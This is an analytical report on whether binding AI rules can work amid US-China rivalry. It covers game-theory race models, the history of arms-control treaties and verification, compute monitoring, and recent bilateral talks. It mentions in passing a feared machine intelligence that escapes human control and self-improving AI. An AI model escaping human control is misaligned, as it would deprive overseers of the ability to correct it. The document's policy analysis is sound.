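# Feasibility of binding AI governance under competition between major powers

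## What makes a rule binding, and how a race works against it

Binding AI governance means placing developers of advanced artificial intelligence under obligations that someone else can enforce. Such obligations might cap the computing power used to train a model, require a safety test before release, or slow the whole field by international agreement. Companies in the United States and China lead in frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, and both governments favour rapid development. Neither government can legislate for the other, so what each will impose on its own companies depends a good deal on what it expects the other to do.

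Whether binding rules are feasible also matters outside law, because people who want to lower the risks of advanced AI have to divide money and careers between technical alignment research and governance work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Governance work deals with the laws, agreements, institutions and checking methods that constrain developers. It would achieve little if competition between the two powers made binding rules impossible, but giving up on those rules early would be a serious mistake if competition only made them difficult.

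### Obligations and pledges

A binding rule is a legal obligation that an outside authority or another state can enforce by penalizing violators. How tightly it binds depends on who owes the obligation, who checks compliance, and what the penalty is. Suppose a statute required every developer of a frontier model to let a government inspector test it before release, and fined those that didn't. Without the inspector, violations would go unseen, and if the fine were smaller than the profit from releasing a month early, a company could treat it as a fee and break the rule anyway.

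A voluntary commitment is a pledge that its maker can drop without legal penalty. A company that promises on its website to run the same test may lose staff or customers if it breaks its word, but no court imposes that loss, and the company can rewrite the promise once it becomes inconvenient.

A document's label is a poor guide to whether it is binding or voluntary. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, described a recent US executive order on AI as voluntary on paper. Within days, he said, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, to take a model offline. Such an order binds in practice even if its text calls it voluntary. The opposite case is common between states. A treaty binds its parties in law, but no world police force enforces it. The penalty for a breach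 comes mostly from the other parties, who can resume what they had given up or cut off trade. They can do so only if they notice the breach, so much depends on verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

### Who is racing

A race is a competition in which each side gains by being first and loses ground by slowing down alone. In AI, states compete for military and economic position, and companies within them compete for customers, investors and researchers.

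The levels call for different remedies. A national law can bind all of a country's developers, so no company loses to a domestic rival by obeying. But it doesn't bind foreign companies, and the usual argument against passing such a law is that another country could take the lead. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes the reasoning he often hears in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine intelligence that escapes human control; it cannot slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't.

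Governments that accept this reasoning tend to adopt accelerationist policy, which puts faster AI development ahead of restrictions on it. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is a clear example. The plan is about "winning the race", and it tells agencies to revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment" and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that, for military AI, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

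### Two games

In a simple game-theory model, two sides each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. The numbers below are one side's payoffs, which show only how good each outcome is for that side. They are invented, and the other side faces the same table.

| | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| This side restrains | 10 | 0 |
| This side races | 12 in the first game, 8 in the second | 4 |

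In the first game, if its rival holds back, a side gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 4, when both could have had 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because even a side that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing.

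Now suppose that racing alone is also dangerous to the racer, because a side that rushes may build a system it cannot control, and that this danger cuts the payoff from racing alone to 8. Restraint is now the best answer to restraint (10 against 8), while racing remains the best answer to racing (4 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side's best choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to its rival's restraint. The expected payoff is 10*p* from restraint and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*, from racing, so restraint is at least as good when *p* is at least 2/3. If Washington or Beijing puts the chance of the other's restraint at sixty per cent, it will race, even though it would much prefer that neither did. If the danger also lowers the payoff from mutual racing, say from 4 to 2, the threshold falls to one half.

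The first game also gives a rough estimate of how large the penalty for breaking a binding rule must be. Suppose a court imposes an expected penalty *F* on any side that races, whatever the other side does. Racing now pays (12 − *F*)*p* + (4 − *F*)(1 − *p*), and restraint is at least as good once *p* ≥ 2 − *F*/2. If *F* is below 2, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. If *F* is 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which a side restrains if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. If *F* is above 4, restraint is best regardless. Because *F* is an expected penalty, the actual penalty must be twice *F* if inspectors catch only half of all breaches.

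Between states there is usually no such court, so the penalty has to come from the rival's response. If the first game repeats every year, a state that cheats gains 2 for each year its breach goes unseen and loses 6 in each year after the other side answers in kind. Quick detection therefore provides much of the deterrence that a court would. Deterrence also depends on there being later years in which to retaliate, because once one side has won a race for good, the other can no longer respond.

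The heads of two AI companies have stated preferences that fit an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange as the starting point for a model discussed below. The statements call for some caution, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would lose nothing by saying the same thing in public.

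Much also depends on who bears the risk in a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated race in which unsafe development moves a player forward 1.5 steps a round and safe development 1 step, with a prize of 100 for whoever is ahead at the end. The main result is that players who fall behind turn to unsafe development. Unsafe play dominates in each round, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. The only harm from unsafe play is therefore the risk of a setback to the winner. The fear about advanced AI is of a disaster that everyone shares, which requires a different model.

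### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team therefore does not care who succeeds when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

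Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader picks safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with probability of about *s* − *D*, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the second team's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Staying behind is at least as good when *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. If the leader picks a higher *s*, the second team does better by lowering its own safety enough to overtake.

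With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 0.6 risk of disaster. At that level the second team is indifferent, because staying behind gives it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the same as overtaking with safety of 0.2. If the leader had chosen safety of 0.5, overtaking would have given the second team nearly 0.3 and staying behind only 0.25. Halving the enmity to 0.25 doubles the leader's maximum safety to 0.8. The leader can choose complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, while two teams that are level take no precautions.

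This is a trap in the same sense as the prisoner's dilemma, because the teams' corner-cutting doesn't change who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, calculates a team's average payoff as expected safety multiplied by 1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is enmity. With two teams, enmity of 0.5, and capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 0.5, expected safety is 1/3 and each team's average payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen full safety, the more capable team would still have won, and the average payoff would have been 0.75.

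The best-known finding of *Racing to the Precipice* is that information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and a higher μ makes skill matter more and corner-cutting less. For two teams with maximal enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero when teams know nothing, 1/3 when each knows its own capability, and 5/12 when all capabilities are public. Teams have more reason to cut precautions when they can see a rival close behind. But private knowledge can also be riskier than public knowledge. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 7/9 with private knowledge, 2/3 with public knowledge, and 1/2 when teams know nothing, which is still the safest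 case.

More teams usually raise the risk. When capabilities are public and μ equals the enmity, the risk is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. The exception is private knowledge at high capability, where only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win as the number of teams grows. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most promising interventions are encouraging groups to merge and building trust to reduce enmity.

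### What later models change

In the model, all competitors move once and at the same time, so none can watch a rival and respond. The highest score is certain to win, and only the winner's carelessness matters. Later papers have relaxed each of these assumptions, and doing so changes the conclusion about information.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states in which luck matters, so a lead only raises the chance of winning. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much. By the paper's formula, a net lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and 98 per cent of the time at 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects: states that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety drastically.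 The first effect is stronger unless small leads decide the race, so public knowledge is on the whole safer than private knowledge. This nearly reverses the 2013 result, which depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. Mistaken fear of a rival can also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

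The effect of the gap between leader and laggard depends on how hostile they are. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise earlier work by Stafford and co-authors, a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between mild ones. In the milder case, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. The danger is a laggard that is both hostile and capable. *The IAEA Solution* suggests a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself, because each side keeps getting something it would lose by leaving.

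Newer work mostly agrees with older work on the effect of the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across most mental work. Dividing the same resources among more firms shifts the balance towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Competition can also slow firms down, however. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may hold back from the market to learn from a rival's experiments.

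Letting competitors watch and respond to each other makes the largest difference. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms push their technology forward until they stop for good, and the further the leading firm goes, the higher the rate at which a disaster ends everything for both. Each firm wants to stop once the proportional gain in profit from another step no longer exceeds that rate. If each sees at once when the other has stopped, both stop by a definite ceiling. Perfect visibility therefore makes restraint possible, but the ceiling is still too high. In one of the paper's examples, the formulas imply that a firm with no active rival stops after about 1.9 units of development, with a 44 per cent risk of disaster along the way, while two rivals stop at about 3.5, with a risk of 78 per cent.

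Fudenberg and Koh then consider what happens when firms can't quickly see a rival stop. If the news arrives too slowly, a firm that stops alone falls behind for so long that both firms keep racing forever, and disaster is certain. They also vary trust by letting each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both possible, as in the assurance game above. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

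At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can for a while make coordination harder. Two firms can coordinate by stopping together or by stopping in turn, a distinction Clark highlights in his summary in *Import AI 468*. Faster detection helps the firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner, but it also helps a firm that wants to wait until the other has stopped. As monitoring improves from a low level, waiting becomes attractive before stopping first does, so the agreement to stop together breaks down and returns only once detection is fast enough. In this model, a partial monitoring system may therefore be worse than either a good one or none.

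Most current proposals are for pacing rather than a permanent stop. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities across all leading developers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models it with a safety threshold that rises at a steady speed *g* as alignment research and institutions improve, on a scale where 1 is the fastest that capabilities can grow. Disaster is possible only when capabilities exceed the threshold. Suppose the yearly risk is then constant. Two equally advanced firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if that risk exceeds (1 − *g*) times the yearly profit growth that comes from advancing together at full speed. If that growth is 10 per cent and safety advances at half the maximum speed of capabilities, the cut-off is a 5 per cent yearly risk of disaster.

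Either side may still race even if both would gain from pacing. When danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium; when it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria; when it is high, only pacing is. Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the fastest possible development. Technical safety research therefore helps restraint but cannot be relied on to produce it. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because the longer a company can keep a stronger model secret from its rivals, the larger the lead it can build by cheating.

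The 2013 paper and the 2026 papers disagree less than they appear to, because they consider different kinds of information. In a race with a single move, a team that knows how capable its rival is mostly uses that knowledge to decide how much to skimp on safety. If the race continues over time, each side can respond to the other's restraint with its own, provided it can see what the other is doing. Inspections that report conduct are therefore more promising than inspections that only rank the sides by capability. These results all come from models with invented payoffs. The two 2026 papers by Fudenberg and Koh also model only two players, both profit-seeking firms, though the papers suggest that the results may carry over to the United States and China.

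### Is there a race?

Some critics reject the premise that AI development is a race. Arbel and Tokson point out that a race has a finish line and AI has none. Knowledge also leaks, so one developer's faster progress tends to speed up its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked; the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own. Leads have lasted in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, but those depend on factories and craft knowledge that are hard to copy. Graylin adds that China's main AI policy aims to spread good-enough AI through industry, and that its government already regulates AI more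 heavily than European governments do.

Critics of the race argument say it serves the interests of the people who make it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that opponents of a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill all warned that regulation would hand the advantage to China. More recently the same argument has won the industry subsidies and other state support. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. Its best example is R1, a model that DeepSeek trained on a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls. People in Washington saw the model's success as proof that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took it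 as proof that the blockade had failed.

Opponents of the race metaphor have interests too. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) was published by Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, and US chip controls are meant to hold China back. Positions have also changed with circumstances. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that Amodei warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but that by 2025 he was advocating winning it. By September 2026 he was calling for pacing.

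Even if the critics are right that the story is self-serving, it can still describe real incentives, because the games above depend on what each government expects. A government that wrongly believes racing alone yields 12 will race just as surely as one that is right. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thompson interviewed, takes roughly this position. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma is real, but he doubts the idea that usually makes it look hopeless, which is that the first country to reach superintelligence will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and be able to disable its rival's nuclear forces. China's interest in factories also doesn't mean that its companies are ignoring the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along other lines of progress, partly because of the constraints they face. Martin Chorzempa of the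 Peterson Institute told Thompson that both DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, name AGI as their goal, and that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security.

The critics' facts also affect the games above, because a smaller prize makes restraint easier to sustain. If knowledge leaks, the side that races alone gains less and the side that holds back loses less. If the payoff from racing alone stays at 8, as in the assurance game, and the payoff from restraining alone rises from 0 to 3, restraint yields 3 + 7*p* on average and racing yields 4 + 4*p*. The confidence each side needs that the other will hold back then falls from two thirds to one third.

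Arbel and Tokson allow one possible exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. A lead of that kind might compound faster than rivals could copy it. They doubt that it would last, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips and electricity would remain scarce. Developers on both sides are still pursuing self-improvement. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Clark tracks a test of how well AI systems can improve other models, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 per cent in September 2025 and a system from the start-up Intology has since reached 44.7 per cent. Such scores show that AI systems are taking over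 parts of the research, but not whether the gains compound. If they do, a state that cheats on an agreement may never face the later rounds in which the other side could punish it.

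## Arms treaties between rivals: battleships, biological weapons and missiles

In the repeated games above, restraint lasts only if each side soon notices when the other stops holding back. States have tried for about a century to sustain such restraint in weapons through treaties. Three of these treaties, on battleships, biological weapons and nuclear missiles, had very different outcomes, and much of the difference comes from how easily each side could check whether the other was complying.

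### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Arming is expensive and often leaves rivals where they started relative to each other, so even hostile states should gain by agreeing to do less of it. They seldom do, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think this explanation is incomplete, because a state could end its rival's suspicion by allowing inspections. They think arms control is rare because inspections reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack the base.

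A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay. It also must not give the watching side such a military advantage that it would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period the first state can spend *k* on a weapon, which it completes with probability λ. If we ignore the discounting of later payoffs, a deal can hold when

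[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here τ is the chance that the other side detects an unfinished attempt, *S* is the largest reward that side can offer for compliance, and *G* is how much better off the cheater is with a finished weapon than after getting caught. The left-hand side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is its expected gain from trying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *k* is 1, *S* is 20 and *G* is 50. If a secret attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the other side must be able to detect at least 11 per cent of attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, it must detect 31 per cent. Sometimes spies and satellites can detect enough attempts, and the two sides can sign without inspections. Otherwise they need inspections, but the security requirement limits how much access inspectors can have. If any access good enough to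 catch more than 25 per cent of attempts would also show the watching side where to strike, no level of access satisfies both governments in the second case, and they go on arming.

One surprising result is that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, however much the cheat stood to gain. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see a breach at once and could respond as it would have without a treaty, so signing would not weaken its position. A decisive advantage, which some people expect from AI, makes closer monitoring necessary but does not by itself rule out a deal.

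### Battleships

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then dominated naval war. The treaty let the United States and the British Empire keep 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each ("The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1922). Reaching those limits meant scrapping more than 1.6 million tons of ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025). In the London treaty of 1930, the parties agreed not to start building replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

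Neither treaty provided for inspections, and Coe and Vaynman show that the governments thought them unnecessary. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report a new one long before it could fight. The British Admiralty saw "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but it would have made little difference.

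The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but reached no agreement. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so only inspectors could have checked such limits. Inspection was technically possible, since the Allies had already done it in defeated Germany. But the British government did not want anyone to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and American officials worried that inspections would teach Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

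Japan had good reasons to accept a smaller fleet than its rivals. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan began the talks with 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States and a GDP 18 per cent as large. The treaty allowed it 60 per cent of the American tonnage. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that mutual limits would hold down a fleet Japan could not hope to match. Others in the Japanese navy thought war with the United States was inevitable and wanted to prepare for it. They eventually prevailed. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political change in Japan and Germany.

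### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further on paper. Its members promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile, or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins for hostile purposes. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) recounts that non-aligned states pressed for strict verification but did not get it. A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials had assumed Moscow would refuse on-site inspections, according to Cross (2021).

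The Soviet Union had run a germ weapons programme since about 1928. Some time between 1969 and 1971, its leaders decided to build a much larger one based on genetic engineering (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). They signed the convention anyway. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* puts the programme's eventual workforce at about 65,000 people across 40 to 50 sites. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and many of its plants also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products.

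The secret lasted until 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected. Britain and the United States protested in May 1990, and the Soviet government sent a false reply. The official who delivered it, Kanatjan Alibekov, later called it "a lie from beginning to end", according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. In the repeated game above, a side that cheated undetected for seventeen years, gaining 2 a year, would be ahead by 34, and the other side would need almost six years of retaliation to cancel that out.

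Zilinskas gives several reasons for the Soviet decision. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov found that promising weapons was the surest way to get it funded. The armed forces tended to copy any new American technology. Many officials also doubted that President Richard Nixon had really ended the US programme in 1969. Soviet visitors toured former American weapons buildings in 1972, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the US programme had ended but may not have told civilian decision-makers, whom proper inspections might have reassured.

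Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why inspections were so hard to arrange. They sort weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, but military and civilian uses of modern biotechnology are hard to distinguish, so an inspector would need close access. Because the technology is spread through ordinary industry, that access would also expose many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and they also place drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970 in it. Of the five, only biotechnology has a treaty, and that treaty has no means of verification. In substance the rivals reached no deal, which is what Coe and Vaynman's reasoning predicts.

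Smithson thinks the pessimism has gone too far, because UN inspectors in Iraq after 1991 forced the government to admit that it had made biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit to the chance defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. They also report that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams, which is what governments fear when they consider admitting inspectors. Iraq could not easily refuse inspections because it had just lost a war. The United States was freer to refuse, and under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama it rejected a protocol to strengthen the convention, arguing that the measures would not achieve meaningful verification. Klotz (2019) objects that the protocol's main purpose was transparency. A review conference in 2022 reopened the subject after a long stall, according to *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Stiefel, Essix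 and colleagues, 2025).

### Missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The reference page *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* puts the Soviet share at 1,846 and the American share at 846.

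Earlier treaties had covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. The INF missiles were smaller and rode on mobile launchers that could move at night, so the two sides needed inspectors on the ground. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused because it suspected the United States wanted to study its other weapons. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants that held secrets about stealth technology and radar.

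In the second round, the negotiators narrowed inspectors' access to a single production plant, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. American officials accepted that some violations could go undetected. The treaty also set an end date for the inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe see as another way of limiting what each side could learn. A joint commission handled the practical problems. According to the U.S. Department of State, it met 26 times in thirteen years and agreed on 16 amendments to the inspection procedures.

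Coe and Vaynman treat this as their best example of a deal with inspections, but it also shows a weakness in their theory. The missiles were much the same in 1987 as in 1983, but inspections were better designed and Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. If the danger of inspections depends so much on what leaders believe, it is easier to use the theory to explain a treaty afterwards than to predict one. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because leaders may accept a trade-off that their predecessors considered prohibitive.

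Gorbachev's conduct in 1987 is good evidence that checking compliance matters. That year he signed the INF Treaty and accepted its inspectors, but Smithson records that he also approved a billion-dollar, five-year plan for new biological weapons. The INF inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile and withdrew in 2019. The encyclopedia article *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* dates Russia's exit to August 2025. Relations had worsened for many other reasons by then, so the end of inspections may not have caused the breach, but it made a breach easier to hide.

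### Talk, but don't sign

Opponents of an AI treaty draw a different lesson. *AI Dialogue with China*, released by the free-market R Street Institute in May 2026, a week before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, recommends dialogue, crisis channels and voluntary norms, but no formal limits. R Street argues that a treaty can hurt a country that keeps it in two ways. A rival can leave openly and build what it likes while its former partners remain constrained, as R Street believes happened with the naval treaty. Or it can stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. R Street blames both failures on difficult verification and easy defection, and thinks an AI treaty would have the same problems.

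This doesn't fit the 1922 naval treaty well. Verification was easy, and Japan left by giving the notice that the treaty required. Under the same clause, that notice ended the treaty for every party. Britain, the United States and France accepted new limits in 1936, but with clauses that released them if countries outside the agreement built bigger ships.

It is harder to say whether the treaty favoured Japan while it lasted. It restricted new bases in the western Pacific, which left the United States weaker in any war fought there. But the American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's, and an open race would probably have left Japan further behind. The treaty also pushed navies towards aircraft carriers, because they had nearly filled their battleship quotas and barely used their carrier quotas, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the conference. Carriers later mattered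 more than any other ships in the Pacific war. The treaty did not settle the conflict between Japan and the United States, and countries went on competing in other weapons. But it held for twelve years, which would be a very long time in AI, and ended with two years' warning. That is a reasonable result for an agreement that needed no inspectors.

R Street's case is stronger on biological weapons, because the Soviet programme shows how badly a ban can fail when nobody can check compliance. But the convention did not disarm the United States. Nixon had ended the American programme more than two years before the signing, so the country would probably have had no biological weapons in the 1980s even without a treaty. The sensible conclusion from the Soviet case is to avoid treaties that nobody can verify, which is a narrower rule than signing nothing.

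The INF Treaty, which R Street leaves out, shows that the narrower rule is workable. Two governments that deeply distrusted each other agreed on inspections and destroyed thousands of missiles. The treaty is a less complete precedent for AI, because missiles are physical objects with no civilian use, while a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The United States also stayed in the treaty for five years after it first accused Russia of cheating, which supports a complaint from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), another sceptical think tank, that Washington keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. An AI treaty would need to specify in advance what counts as a serious breach and what happens next, since waiting five years could do far more harm with AI than it did with cruise missiles.

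### Is there a tonnage for AI?

R Street also argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". It says that counting a model's parameters, the adjustable values set by training, gives little idea of what the model can do, and that a research programme that breaks a treaty looks just like one that complies. Vaynman and Volpe also expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military AI will look like civilian AI and will be in use almost everywhere.

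Parameters are a poor candidate. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests a better one, compute, which is the processing used to train a model. A frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips, along with the power and cooling to run them, so it is more like a battleship under construction than a fermenter. But a battleship took years to build and a training run takes months, so inspectors would have to work much faster.

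Tonnage was an imperfect measure too. Negotiators had to agree to define it as the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel. It did not measure the quality of the guns or the crew, and aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons did not count. The measure lasted because battleships changed slowly. Compute will probably go out of date sooner as a measure, since better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of processing, and reasoning models can gain abilities from extra processing after training. A treaty based on compute would need frequent revision.

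A limit on all very large training runs would also avoid some of the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because inspectors need to separate military from civilian uses only if the treaty treats them differently. Coe and Vaynman similarly point out in a footnote that the great powers of the 1920s could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles to avoid having to tell army lorries from civilian ones, but that the cost to the civilian economy might have been too high. A cap on training would likewise deprive the public of whatever benefits larger models would have brought.

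The conflict between transparency and security would remain. The same cluster of chips may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and a monitor who checks its training runs could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reports only whether a country is complying, much as the INF sensor did, but concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state. He also expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads each side to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access.

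Something similar happened in 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. A first agreement on AI might well be partial in the same way. In Daley's own example, each side must declare any training run above a set size and open it to monitoring, but the agreement doesn't cap what either side may build.

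Even this assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises more than they want to keep their own plans secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states would be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a low priority, but that this might change as the risks became more pressing. Daley points to a harder problem. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the trailing country would welcome monitoring, but the leader would have little reason to agree to it.

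## The talks on AI between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024. By early December 2026 the talks had produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, and an understanding about military AI that only the American side has described in any detail. None of these is a binding rule. They do not limit what either country may build, and they give nobody the power to check compliance or penalise a breach.

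### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules. The United States called the talks "candid and constructive", and China described them in equally polite terms. But the United States complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and China complained about American limits on AI chip sales.

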